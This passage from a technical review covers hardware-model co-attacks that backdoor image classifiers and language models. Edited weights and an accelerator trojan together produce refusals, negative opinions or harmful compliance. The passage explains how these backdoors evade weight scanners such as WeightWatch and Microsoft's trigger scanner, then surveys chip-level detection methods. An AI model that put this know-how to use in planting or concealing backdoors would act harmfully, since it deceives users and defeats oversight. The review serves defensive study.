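| LeNet | 0.05% / 0.06% | 0.02% / 0.05% |
| VGG-16 | 0.08% / 0.10% | 1.14% / 3.39% |

The overheads "as low as 0.01%" in the abstract apply to the large ResNet18 accelerator. The same trojan is much more conspicuous in the VGG-16 accelerator, because that design is compact and draws only 0.7 milliwatts.

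Amgain and colleagues also call the trojan undetectable in their abstract, but they did not run any hardware detection tests. They argue that logic tests would almost never produce the right internal values by chance, and that normal differences between chips would hide the trojan's extra power use. Both arguments are plausible for the ResNet18 accelerator, but a 3.39% increase in power is harder to dismiss without a measurement.

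### Why a language model needs a different payload

In November 2026, Amgain, Paria and colleagues extended the attack to language models in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* Four of the five researchers had also worked on HAMLOCK.

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, selects one and adds it to the text. HAMLOCK's payload changes one score by a fixed amount, which is enough to choose a class for a classifier but not to write a sentence. If the trojan raised the score of "No" at every step, the model would write "No No No". If it did so only once, the model would continue normally after "No" and might write "No problem". A reply such as "I don't like Paris" also has to mention whatever the user asked about, so no fixed list of score changes would work for every prompt.

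The researchers first tried activation steering, which adds fixed numbers to a model's activations to push it towards a certain behaviour. Steering let the model write its own sentences, but the chip had to store too many numbers. On Llama-2-7B, adding 2,048 numbers made the model refuse up to 82% of triggered prompts. With only 100 numbers, it refused at most 27%, compared with about 8% without steering.

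### Comparisons instead of a threshold

HAMLOCK's method of detecting the trigger also worked less well, because the trigger word can appear anywhere in a text and its effect on an activation depends on the words around it. To detect the word reliably, the attacker has to make the signal stronger, which makes the edit to the weights easier to find. In one series of tests, strengthening the signal raised the share of triggers detected from 79% to 98%. But it also raised the share of triggered prompts caught by WeightWatch, which looks for unusual activity along the directions of the weight changes, from 4.5% to 87.5%.

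The new trojan compares activations with each other. Suppose two activations normally lie between 1 and 3. An ordinary word might give 1.8 and 2.4, while the trigger gives 2.5 and 1.9. None of these values is unusual, but the trigger reverses their order. If the surrounding text raises both values equally or multiplies them by the same positive factor, their order does not change.

A single comparison would give the required result by chance about half the time, so the trojan makes up to eight and activates only if all of them do. If the comparisons were independent, all eight would still give the required result by chance for one token in 256 (2^8), which is far too often. The researchers chose comparisons that rule out different ordinary tokens and edited the weights to separate the trigger more clearly.

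The weight edit mattered more for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-2-7B. Without it, the comparisons still detected 97.4% of triggered prompts in Llama-2-7B and rarely reacted to others, but in Qwen2.5-3B they reacted to every prompt.

With the edit and the chosen settings, the comparisons detected 98 to 100% of triggered prompts in three models, but also reacted to 0.7 to 1.7% of ordinary prompts. In a separate test of the same method on Llama-2-7B, the false-positive rate was higher, at 3.5%.

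### A key that the chip supplies

Once the comparisons succeed, the trojan overwrites a few internal values in two or three later layers. In the refusal test on Llama-2-7B, it changed ten of the thousands of values in each of two layers, so the chip had to store only 20 numbers. The model then refused every triggered prompt.

These numbers act as a key and do not describe the refusal. They are higher than any the researchers had seen in those positions on ordinary text. A second edit to the weights makes the model begin the attacker's reply when the key appears. The trojan leaves the layer's other values unchanged, so the model still has the information it needs to fit the reply to the prompt. The trojan supplies the key at only one token per reply, and the model writes the rest on its own.

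The weights can therefore recognise the trigger and produce the response, but only the chip connects the two. A user who typed the trigger into the edited model on trusted hardware would get a normal answer.

### Triggers that the model generates

The trigger can appear in the model's answer instead of the prompt. Suppose the attacker chooses the word "OpenAI" and a user asks the model to recommend an AI assistant. If the model mentions OpenAI in its answer, it processes that word like any other text, and the trojan can detect it. A filter that examines only prompts would find nothing suspicious.

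An accelerator normally processes the whole prompt first and then generates the reply token by token. It has a control signal that distinguishes the two phases. The trojan uses this signal to ignore the trigger in prompts and react only when the model has generated it. A backdoor in the weights alone cannot distinguish a trigger in the prompt from one the model generated if the text and its position are the same in both cases.

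Amgain and colleagues tested self-generated triggers only with refusals, because in their other two tasks the prompt already named the target or there was no suitable target for the model to mention. Success rates reached 99.7% on Qwen2.5-3B and 99.9% on Llama-2-7B. The researchers suggest that the model's own output gives a more consistent signal than a word in a prompt.

A harder test used OpenAI as the trigger and included prompts about closely related companies or products. The attack succeeded in 76% of cases and was never triggered by the related names. Concept-ROT, a backdoor entirely in the weights, succeeded in 78% of cases but was also triggered by 70% of the prompts about related names.

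### Results by model and task

The researchers tested three kinds of response: a negative opinion about the topic of the prompt, a refusal to answer a harmless question, and compliance with a harmful request. A separate model judged compliance from up to 256 tokens of the reply. The table gives the percentage success rate on the infected hardware, with the rate for the same weights without the trojan in brackets.

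| Model | Negative opinion | Refusal | Harmful compliance | Refusal, self-generated trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) | 93.7 (3.4) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96.7 (0.5) | 99.9 (3.3) | 82.4 (3.1) | 99.7 (6.4) |
| Llama-2-7B | 90.1 (1.2) | 99.7 (9.4) | 82.0 (0.0) | 99.9 (0.0) |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 89.3 (1.1) | 93.0 (2.8) | 69.2 (13.2) | Not tested |
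| Llama-2-70B | 96.0 (1.3) | 91.5 (1.3) | 78.2 (10.1) | Not tested |

The abstract gives peaks of 99.5% for triggers in prompts and 99.9% for self-generated triggers. The 99.5% figure is slightly lower than the best result in the paper's table, 99.92% for refusals by Qwen2.5-3B. The discussion of DeepSeek-MoE-16B gives a range of 89.3 to 93.0%, which leaves out the model's 69.2% for harmful compliance.

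Harmful compliance was the hardest response to produce in every model the researchers tested for it. The attack still did better at this than BadEdit, a backdoor entirely in the weights. BadEdit reached 66.9% on Qwen2.5-3B and 64.8% on Llama-2-7B. BadEdit was more successful at producing negative opinions in Llama-2-7B, at 98.6%.

Accidental activations are a weakness of the trojan. On ordinary prompts without the trigger, it raised Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate from 1.7% to 5.1%. The increase was about 7 percentage points for DeepSeek-MoE-16B and for Qwen2.5-3B with self-generated triggers. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by less than one point, so an owner who relied on such tests would miss the problem, though counting refusals might reveal it.

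### Four lookup tables and six flip-flops

Amgain and colleagues added the trojan to an open-source FPGA design that runs a language model with only 260,000 weights. The trojan added four lookup tables to the design's 232,998 and six flip-flops to its 141,738. Estimated power rose from 10.294 to 10.301 watts, or 0.07%. Most of that power is static, meaning the chip draws it even when idle. The trojan accounted for 0.9% of the remaining, dynamic power.

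The four extra lookup tables are unlikely to be the whole trojan. Comparing two 32-bit numbers takes 64 input bits, and a lookup table in this type of FPGA accepts six at most, so even one comparison needs at least 11 lookup tables. The design software probably simplified other parts of the circuit at the same time. The same results table shows the share of lookup tables in use rising from 25.78% to 25.82%, which would be about 360 lookup tables on this chip, still only 0.15% of the original design.

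The smallest model in the attack tests has nearly 6,000 times as many weights as the one on the FPGA. The researchers simulated the FPGA design's logic and confirmed that the trojan overwrites the right values. They did not show a complete attack on a language model running on infected hardware.

### Why scans of the checkpoint miss the backdoor

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes an ordinary backdoor as an instruction the model has learned to do what the attacker chose if the trigger phrase appears. Many scanners look for this link between trigger and response, but in a divided backdoor the link exists only in the chip.

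One scanner in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reconstructs a possible trigger and response, then scores the model by how often the trigger produces that response. Even if the scanner found the right trigger for a divided backdoor, the model would keep answering normally and receive a low score.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents Microsoft's scanner, which works because language models tend to memorise the training examples used to implant a backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs using different sampling settings. It then searches the outputs for recurring fragments and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to change the model's output and make it more predictable, and the model processes it almost separately from the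 rest of the prompt.

Amgain and colleagues found that this scanner did not recover the trigger from any model they tested. The models' weights contain no memorised pair of trigger and response, and the trigger does not change their output. The division between model and chip may not be the only reason for the failure, because the scanner's designers assumed that the attacker had trained the backdoor with poisoned examples, whereas this attack edits the weights directly. Amgain and colleagues do not report how the scanner performed on BadEdit, which also edits weights directly.

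The scanner may also miss some ordinary backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to it. This tested the scanner's premise, not its full procedure, but it suggests that some models rarely reveal their triggers.

Direct comparisons with ordinary backdoors provide better evidence that dividing a backdoor makes it harder to detect. The usual measure is the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. WeightWatch scored 1.00 on BadEdit, an ordinary backdoor, in every test but only 0.48 to 0.54 on the divided one. For HAMLOCK, two methods that look for suspicious images scored 0.89 to 1.00 on an ordinary backdoor and 0.47 to 0.51 on the divided one. Two other scanners, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, also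 missed HAMLOCK, but they missed the ordinary backdoor too, so those results provide little evidence that the division helped.

Retraining the model does not reliably remove the signal either. Against fine-tuning and pruning, HAMLOCK's one-neuron version still succeeded 100% of the time and its three-neuron version at least 89.5% of the time. The edited network already classifies marked images correctly, so further training has no error to correct. The language-model attack still succeeded in 84 to 96% of cases after CROW, a retraining method meant to remove backdoors.

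A model that behaves normally on one trusted machine can misbehave on another, even when every chip is genuine. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), Möller, Imgrund and colleagues edited image-recognition networks so that a chosen picture received different labels on different Nvidia processors. The processors add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding slightly. The edit puts the boundary between two classes so close to the picture that this difference decides the label. The attack succeeded more than 94% of the time for almost every pair of processors. But one step of fine-tuning left at most 6% of these backdoors working, because even a small change in the weights moves the boundary. HAMLOCK's signal is much stronger than a rounding error, which helps it survive fine-tuning.

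Tests on the delivered device can find more because they examine the model and the chip together. BEAT, a method for detecting backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, caught 93 to 97% of triggered prompts when the attack began with the first token of the reply. When Amgain and colleagues delayed the attack by 32 tokens, BEAT caught only 5 to 12%, because the reply began with an ordinary refusal. Comparing the device's answers with those from trusted hardware would not depend on how the reply begins, but the test would still have to activate the trojan.

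### What the attacker has to control

Both attacks require someone who can change the weights and the circuit, most likely a supplier who receives a customer's model, builds an accelerator for it and returns the two together. If the customer trained the model, scanning the checkpoint before sending it would not find the backdoor, because the supplier can edit the weights afterwards. The customer could look for changes by comparing the weights in the device with the original file, but the researchers assume that the device does not allow this, for example because the weights are fixed in the chip or encrypted.

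Alternatively, someone could publish an edited model for the customer to download, and the supplier could adapt the trojan to it. The two do not have to agree on the details beforehand. A foundry employee acting alone would have a harder time, because the layout of a programmable accelerator does not contain the customer's weights.

A customer who installs a clean model after delivery would remove HAMLOCK's signal but not the trojan. But the supplier's compiler might edit that model too. Ahmed and colleagues tested a compromised compiler that added a trojan with little effect on the accelerator's speed. It left the weights alone, so their experiment doesn't show that a compiler could also make the model changes a divided backdoor needs.

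HAMLOCK's threat model covers custom chips for small devices and excludes commercial GPUs and CPUs. In an accelerator for one fixed model, the designer knows which circuit computes the signalling neuron. A more flexible accelerator assigns neurons to circuits when it loads the model, so the attacker also needs a compiler that sends the right neurons to the infected circuits. Many small accelerators use 8-bit integers, which have no exponent for the trojan to check. It could compare their highest bits instead, but the researchers tested HAMLOCK with 32-bit floating-point numbers.

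The evidence is weakest on whether hardware tests would find these trojans. Amgain and colleagues left physical side-channel tests out of their evaluation. They state in their abstract that the attack evades inspection of the RTL code, but they mostly argue that existing tools should miss the trojan and report no detection scores. They did simulate 50,000 to 100,000 random inputs without activating the payload, but random inputs are a poor substitute for real text. In the test on Qwen2.5-3B, 1.7% of ordinary prompts activated the trojan. At that rate, 300 such prompts would activate it about five times, so a simulation with real prompts might trigger the payload.

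### If the weights were in an analogue crossbar

The researchers did not test either attack on a chip that computes in non-volatile memory, so the following is inferred from how the attacks and crossbars work.

The trojan could read activations after the ADC. A trojan that compares two activations would probably tolerate a gradual loss of conductance better than one that checks a single activation against a threshold. Suppose the trigger gives activations of 3.0 and 2.5. If every conductance falls by 10%, they become 2.7 and 2.25. Their order is unchanged, but a trojan that switches on when the first exceeds 2.8 would no longer do so. Uneven changes could still reverse the order, for example if the first activation fell by 20% to 2.4 and the second stayed at 2.5. The attacker might have to adjust the trojan or the weights for each chip.

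Small edits might also disappear when the chip writes the weights. A cell with 16 levels covering weights from −1 to 1 has steps of about 0.13, so a weight changed by 0.03 usually rounds to the same level as before. This would be a problem for the language-model attack, which spreads its changes over many weights in a layer. HAMLOCK changes a few neurons more strongly, so its signal would be more likely to survive.

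The key might not fit into the crossbar's input range, because it consists of unusually high values and a designer would normally set the range to suit ordinary activations. Values above the maximum would be cut off, and the model might no longer recognise the key. A supplier who controls the design could widen the range, but the same number of input bits would then represent ordinary activations less precisely.

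Reading the cells back might not reveal the edited weights, because analogue cells rarely hold exactly the intended value. If write errors of 5% were normal, an edit of 3% would not stand out in any one cell, and the owner would have to look for a pattern across many cells.

The hidden subnetwork in *Hu-Fu* might be the easiest to adapt. A trojan that switched off selected rows of the crossbar would remove their weights from every sum at once without changing any cells, but the attacker would have to design the subnetwork around complete rows. When Li and colleagues placed a similar restriction on their subnetwork, limiting it to two of every eight input channels, the success rate fell from 92.6% to 70.4%.

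## Finding a trojan before the chip is used

Scanning a model cannot reveal a trojan in the circuit that runs it, so engineers also have to examine the chip. They can search the design before manufacture, test the finished chips, measure their power consumption or magnetic fields, and cut a few of them open. A check on the design cannot find a trojan added later, and most checks on finished chips need a trusted reference to compare the chips with.

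Researchers have tried random simulation, formal verification and power analysis on neural-network accelerators. Most of the other detection rates below come from processors, encryption circuits and general research chips, so they may not apply to accelerators.

### Searching the design for suspicious logic

A trigger that waits for a rare combination of signals is unusual because each of its many inputs hardly ever affects the output. FANCI, a tool that researchers at Columbia University introduced in 2013, looks for this pattern by estimating how often changing one input would change a given wire. For an ordinary AND gate with two inputs, this is half the time. If a trigger fires only when 32 signals are all 1, changing one signal changes the output only when the other 31 are already 1, which is one combination in about 2.1 billion. FANCI flags wires with very low estimates for an engineer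 to review. Related methods run the designer's own tests and flag logic that never influences the result.

These methods need the design files but no clean copy of the chip. However, an attacker can evade them by comparing the 32 signals in groups of four over several clock cycles. Within each group, changing one signal affects the result for only one of the eight combinations of the other three, which looks normal. Circuits without trojans also contain rarely used logic, such as the part of an accelerator that handles overflowing sums, so engineers have to sort through false alarms.

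Other tools learn from examples. *TROJAN-GUARD* (Thorat, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) trained graph neural networks, which process a circuit as a set of linked nodes, to recognise trojans in RTL code. On the researchers' own dataset, the tool found 92.30% of the trojans, and 98.66% of its alarms were correct.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common trojans are. If half of the test designs were infected, the tool must have raised a false alarm on about 1.3% of the clean ones. At that rate, a company that screened 1,000 purchased blocks, one of them infected, would get about 13 false alarms. That is a manageable number to review, but a trained detector may miss trojans that do not resemble those it was trained on.

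### Formal verification of a digit-recognition accelerator

Formal verification proves that a design obeys a stated rule for every possible input. In *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*, Chen, Huang and colleagues tried it on an accelerator that recognises handwritten digits with 99.64% accuracy. They designed five trojans that each wait for a particular input sequence and then for a set number of clock cycles.

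Four of the five trojans feed wrong data into the convolution circuit. Replacing one pixel in the convolution window reduced accuracy only to 96.96%, while replacing the weights reduced it to 6.32%. The fifth copies the weights and biases to the chip's output without affecting accuracy. On average, the trojans added 0.4% to the circuit's area and 0.33% to its power consumption.

The researchers simulated the accelerator with randomly chosen images for seven days without activating the trigger. They then gave a commercial verification tool two rules: data for the convolution had to come from the on-chip memory, and stored weights could not reach the chip's outputs without passing through the convolution circuit. The tool found a path that broke the rules in all five infected designs, in an average of 0.3 seconds. It did not need the trigger sequence, because the forbidden path is part of the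 circuit even when the trojan is dormant.

However, Chen and colleagues wrote the rules with their own trojans in mind. A trojan that changes a product inside the convolution circuit would satisfy both rules. To exclude such a trojan, the designer would have to prove that the circuit's arithmetic matches the model exactly, which takes far more computation for a large network. Ahmed and colleagues, whose trojan adds to a network's final scores, left tests of such checkers to future work.

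A path rule might work well against HAMLOCK and its language-model version, whose designers reported no scores from RTL checks. The rule could forbid the connection HAMLOCK needs, which runs from a signalling neuron to the final scores and bypasses the layers in between. It would be easiest to write for an accelerator with separate circuits for each layer, because layers that share arithmetic units legitimately send their data along the same wires.

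### How many tests a trigger can survive

Suppose a trigger fires when k bits match a secret code, and each test sets these bits independently and at random. The trigger then fires once in 2^k tests on average.

| Bits in the trigger | Average number of tests | Time at 30 images a second | Time at 100 million tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 34 seconds | 10 microseconds |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 9.7 hours | 10 milliseconds |
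| 32 | 4.3 billion | 4.5 years | 43 seconds |
| 50 | 1.1 million billion | 1.2 million years | 130 days |

A tester could still be unlucky. The chance that a k-bit trigger fires at least once in n tests is

1 − (1 − 1/2^k)^n

so 1.05 million tests have only a 63% chance of activating a 20-bit trigger. A 95% chance takes about 3.1 million. The last column applies only if the chip receives new random values in every cycle of a 100-megahertz clock. An accelerator usually needs many cycles to process an image.

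In real images, some pixels are nearly always the same colour, and neighbouring pixels tend to match. If 20 pixels near the edge of a digit image are each white 95% of the time, a trigger that requires all of them to be white fires on at least a third of the images. An attacker would instead choose a pattern that real images never contain, such as 20 neighbouring pixels that alternate between black and white. A million images of random noise would probably activate that trigger, but it would probably not fire on any of a million photographs of digits.

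Noise images are less useful for finding a trigger deeper in the network, because the activations there depend on the weights as well as the image, and noise may produce only a narrow range of values. A tester therefore has good reason to use both real images and noise.

The formula also fails for a trigger that uses a counter. The same input may do nothing 2,873 times and activate the trojan the next time, so the number of different inputs matters less than how often the tester repeats them. Resetting the circuit between tests, as FINN's check does, restarts an ordinary digital counter. An attacker could also choose a much higher count than the five in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment.

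### Generating tests for rare events

Test-pattern generation makes a trojan's trigger more likely to activate during testing by using the chip's design to find inputs that put rarely active signals into their rare state. Suppose a trigger requires four independent signals, each in its rare state 1% of the time. Random tests would activate it about once in 100 million attempts. Forcing one of the signals into its rare state would reduce that to about one in a million, and forcing two would reduce it to about one in 10,000. However, the tester does not know which signals the attacker chose, and 1,000 rare signals can form about 41 billion groups of four.

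A company that buys a finished chip normally has no access to its design. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) suggest generating tests for trojans from an open-source processor with the same or a similar instruction set. They identified rare events in that processor, such as a misaligned memory access, and had a language model write programs that cause them. When a program failed, the system returned the error to the model for another attempt. The researchers then ran the successful programs on simulations of two other processors.

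The programs caused 253 of the 304 rare events (83%) in one processor and 86 of 101 (85%) in the other. Coverage in the first processor was complete for instruction decoding but just under 80% for fetching instructions and for accessing memory. For triggers that require several events in sequence, coverage ranged from about 60% to nearly 100%, depending on the part of the processor.

Hasan and colleagues measured whether the events happened, not whether a buyer would notice that a trojan had fired, so these results are not detection rates. They also report no false-alarm rate. They counted a one-bit signal as rare if it spent up to 5% of the time in its less common state, which a trojan designer would consider frequent. When they mapped signals to events, they left out signals that never changed during the benchmark programs, although these are attractive triggers for an attacker.

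An accelerator with a fixed model runs no programs, so the tester can vary only its inputs. If the accelerator is programmable, the tester can also load artificial weights chosen to produce almost any value in an arithmetic unit. This could help find a trojan whose trigger monitors a single activation.

### Memory tests

A common march test, March C−, performs a total of ten reads and writes at each address. It takes about 6.6 milliseconds on the 4 MB memory described earlier, which has 65,536 addresses, at 10 nanoseconds per operation. It finds stuck cells, many cases in which writing one cell changes another, and trojans whose payload is always on. It would miss an RRAM trigger that waits for 2,874 accesses, because it accesses each address only ten times.

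The 2.3-second test described earlier, with 3,500 accesses to every address, would be long enough. But the tester would also have to check for damage before moving on, because accesses to the attacker's reset addresses might switch the trojan off again. Reading the whole memory takes about 0.66 milliseconds, so doing this after each of the 65,536 addresses adds

65,536 × 0.66 ms ≈ 43 s

A factory could hardly spend 45 seconds testing every chip, but a buyer could spend that long on each chip in a sample. If the trigger also requires a particular value in four data bits, random data would match it only once in 16 accesses, and the time spent on accesses would rise to about half a minute, not counting the damage checks.

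### Comparing power consumption

Even a dormant trojan leaks a little current, and its trigger may switch whenever the signals it monitors change, so a tester can run the same inputs on a suspect chip and a clean one and compare their power consumption. Averaging 10,000 measurements reduces random noise by a factor of 100 but does not remove the permanent differences that process variation causes between the two chips.

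In *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations*, Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei (2026) trained a neural network to predict a clean circuit's next power reading from the previous 50. Large prediction errors suggest that the circuit contains a trojan. They used public measurements from an encryption circuit and a serial-communication circuit on FPGAs. The trojans ranged from 0.29% to 4.46% of the original circuit's area.

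To find the smallest detectable change, the researchers added random noise to measurements from clean circuits in place of a dormant trojan's power consumption.

| Added noise, as a share of peak power | Accuracy for dormant trojans |
|---|---|
| 1% | 55.7% |
| 2% | 62.5% |
| 3% | 80.2% |
| 4% | 88.3% |
| 5% | 92.2% |

If half of the measurements were clean, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the method barely worked at 1%. Accuracy for active trojans was 92.4 to 100%. Senevirathne and colleagues do not report false alarms separately, and they acknowledge that a real trojan's power use may not resemble random noise. They also used labelled examples from infected circuits to set the alarm threshold, and a buyer would not normally have these.

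Many trojans in accelerators are well below the 3% level. Chen and colleagues' trojans raised total power consumption by an average of 0.33%, and Ahmed and colleagues' trojans changed it by at most 9 milliwatts, or about 0.5% in the smaller accelerator. The trojan that forces one spiking neuron to fire added 0.028%. These figures are averages, so a trojan that drew most of its power in a few brief moments could still stand out.

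Baltagi, Nasser and Baghdadi applied machine learning to the power consumption of AI accelerators in a 2026 article cited in *An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification* (2026). An accelerator's fixed schedule should make trojans easier to detect this way, because the same image produces nearly the same power trace every time. In a chip that computes in a crossbar, however, the ADCs may use most of the power and hide the power drawn by a small trojan.

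### Magnetic images of a working chip

A power measurement covers the current of the whole chip, so it can easily miss a small trojan. Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, instead made magnetic images that show where the current flows. They placed a diamond about 4 millimetres wide on an opened FPGA. Defects in the diamond glow differently depending on the magnetic field, and a camera records the glow at about 6 micrometres per pixel.

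A neural network then reduced each image to a few numbers, and a clustering program grouped similar images without knowing which circuits were infected. For larger trojans, the method was 87.2% accurate, with 2.4% false positives and 9.8% false negatives. Across all the trojans, accuracy fell to 76.9% and the false-negative rate rose to 36.8%. The smallest detectable trigger took up 0.5% of the circuit's logic, several times the share that the spiking-network trojan took up in its circuit.

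The grouping could reduce the number of chips a buyer has to destroy. If the images of a batch form three groups, the buyer can cut open one chip from each group and compare it with the layout. Ashok and colleagues studied only digital trojans that add logic, not capacitor or RRAM triggers.

### Imaging the die

Cutting a chip open reveals dormant trojans as well as active ones, because the added or altered cells are present even when the trojan is inactive. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues removed the silicon from the back of four research chips, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and compared every standard cell with the design. One group made ten changes per chip, and the other looked for them without knowing where they were. The first group changed the design files rather than the chips, which had already been made, as Ruhr University Bochum's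 *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Replaced cells found, 2026 method | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
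| False alarms for replaced cells, 2026 method | 30 | Over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The original method found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust or debris caused 161 of these alarms, so cleaner samples would reduce the number.

Dorschel and colleagues' 2026 method, applied to the same images, flags a cell when a different cell type fits the image clearly better than the expected one. It found all the replacements, but it raised thousands of false alarms at 65 nanometres because it misclassified bright spots in the images as metal connections. The researchers report fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but their table shows a reduction on only two, since the number at 40 nanometres rose from 11 to 16 for replaced cells.

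The perfect score also depends on which cells the first group replaced. The group chose cells at random, while an attacker would choose cells that look like their replacements. When Dorschel and colleagues tested swaps between the most similar cells, their method missed most swaps within the five identical-looking pairs at 28 nanometres.

The method suits the digital part of an accelerator better than its memory. Memory arrays and ADCs usually have custom layouts instead of standard cells. RRAM cells and magnetic junctions normally sit between the metal layers above the transistors, so an image of the lowest layer would not show whether someone had altered them.

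Imaging also destroys the chip. Ashok and colleagues warn that a foundry could use a second set of masks to infect only part of a batch. If 5% of the chips were infected, a sample of ten would contain no infected chip about 60% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, a tester would need to image 59 chips, which would take nearly three months of continuous imaging at 36 hours each.

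### Speeding up RRAM drift

Because heat and a higher voltage speed up the drift in an RRAM trigger, its designers suggest using them to test memories.

An ordinary march test accesses each address ten times, so the drift would have to be about 290 times faster for the test to activate a trigger designed for 2,874 accesses. A longer test could access each of the 65,536 addresses about 150 times in a tenth of a second, so drift 19 times faster would be enough. Checking for damage would take additional time.

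Since RRAM keeps its state, the tester can also spread the accesses over several sessions. Some manufacturers run chips hot and at raised voltage for hours to remove those that would fail early, and the 45-second test would easily fit within that time.

Heat and voltage can also disturb healthy memory cells, and a tester might mistake the resulting errors for signs of a trojan. Errors that appear only after repeated accesses to one address would be stronger evidence of a trojan. Testing with heat and voltage could be less effective against a capacitor trigger, because hot transistors leak more and the stored charge might drain sooner.

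### Telling a trojan from a sneak path

Sneak paths can make a crossbar give wrong readings even if nobody has tampered with it. In *Detection of Hardware Trojan in Presence of Sneak Path*, Basu, Kule and Rahaman (2021) compared sneak paths with trojans in memristor crossbars. They found that each affects some measurable properties that the other leaves unchanged, so a tester can use these properties to tell them apart. The abstract does not name the properties, but the article's keywords include delays and time measurement.

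Measuring delay could help detect a trojan, as a simplified calculation shows. The time a wire takes to settle is roughly its capacitance divided by the conductance that charges it. With a capacitance of 10 femtofarads and a cell conductance of 5 microsiemens, this is 2 nanoseconds. The sneak path in the earlier example adds 6.7 microsiemens, which shortens the time to about 0.9 nanoseconds and more than doubles the current. If a trojan's transistor instead adds 1 femtofarad to the wire, the time rises to 2.2 nanoseconds but the final current stays the same.

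In a real crossbar, the sneak current depends on the data in the other cells, so the tester would have to store a known pattern first. Process variation also changes the cells and the wires, and could easily hide a 10% difference in delay.

### Self-test of magnetic junctions

*Security Protection for Magnetic Tunnel Junction* (Taheri and Yuan, 2017) presents a self-test to detect whether an attacker has changed the thickness of a junction's free layer, which makes the junction switch too early or too late. A circuit adds a checksum to a test pattern and sends both through an array of junctions. If a junction has not switched by the next clock edge, the received data does not match the checksum and the circuit reports an error.

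In simulation, the test missed every altered thickness at the normal clock speed because even the slowest junction switched in about 2.3 nanoseconds, before the circuit checked the result. Such a mild attack does no harm at that speed but could cause errors if the chip later ran faster, so the researchers recommend running the test at every clock speed the chip will use.

An attacker could also put a trojan in the self-test circuit to suppress the error signal. Taheri and Yuan therefore compared that circuit's current with a reference measurement. They simulated 20 test patterns under each condition and raised an alarm when the result deviated too far from the reference.

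| Allowed deviation | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, process variation | False alarms, temperature variation | Trojan missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| 10% | 0% | 35% | 85% | 20% |
| 25% | 0% | 10% | 65% | 35% |

Process variation here means changes of up to 20% in transistor length, and the temperature ranged from 20 to 120 °C. Taheri and Yuan call the detector's performance under these variations good, but no setting in the table gives low rates of both false alarms and missed trojans. On a small encryption circuit, the most tolerant setting still produced 35% false alarms and missed 60% of the trojan's signals. A tester could reduce the temperature problem by keeping the chip at a constant temperature, but would have no similar way to remove process variation.

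Measuring every junction's resistance directly, as the NIST and Western Digital experiment did in two minutes, would avoid some of these problems, but resistance alone might not reveal a junction that switches too slowly.

### Comparing the device with trusted hardware

After delivery, the buyer can run the same inputs on the device and on a trusted computer and compare the results. This works well against divided backdoors because their payload makes the device's output differ from the correct output of the model it runs. HAMLOCK adds a large number to one class's score, so a single image containing the trigger would reveal the difference.

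If the buyer can read the weights stored in the device, the trusted computer should run those weights. Any difference between its outputs and the chip's beyond rounding error then suggests that the chip is the cause. Otherwise, the buyer has to run the original model, and the supplier's changes to the weights will also cause small differences, which could themselves be a useful warning.

The hardware determines how precise the comparison can be. Integer arithmetic is exact, so an 8-bit digital accelerator's output should match a bit-accurate simulation exactly. Floating-point results can differ slightly because of rounding. In an analogue crossbar, drift and differences between cells could hide a small payload, but are unlikely to hide one as large as HAMLOCK's.

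For a language model, the buyer could feed both systems the same text and compare their next-token scores, so that a rounding difference early in a reply does not change everything after it. But this could miss a trojan that reacts only to words the model has generated, because the device would process the whole text as a prompt. The buyer would also have to let the device generate text, then check its scores on the trusted computer.

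The comparison can detect the trojan only when it fires. If ordinary inputs activate it with probability p, about 3/p tests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one activation. The language-model trojan that reacted to 1.7% of ordinary prompts would require about 175 prompts. A trojan that fires on one image in 10,000 would require about 30,000 images, or 17 minutes at 30 images a second. Testing with ordinary images cannot detect a trojan that responds only to a mark that never appears in them.

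The buyer could look for such a mark by using the model on the trusted computer to calculate images that push individual neurons to unusual values, then running the device on them. For HAMLOCK's one-neuron version, the buyer would need about 64 such images for a first layer with 64 filters. The three-neuron version would be much harder to find, because layers with 64, 128 and 256 filters offer about 2.1 million combinations, and some may not correspond to any image. HAMLOCK also proposes a counter that delays the payload. With this counter, the search could fail even if the buyer found the right image, unless the buyer showed it to the device often enough.

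## Limiting a trojan in a working chip

A trojan with a sufficiently rare trigger can pass every test before delivery, so designers can also build in defences that work while the chip is in use, either by making the trojan harder to activate or by detecting or correcting its effects. Each defence covers only some triggers and payloads. Engineers developed several for ordinary processors or for random faults, so estimates of how well they would stop a trojan in an accelerator are partly guesswork.

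### Scrambling memory addresses

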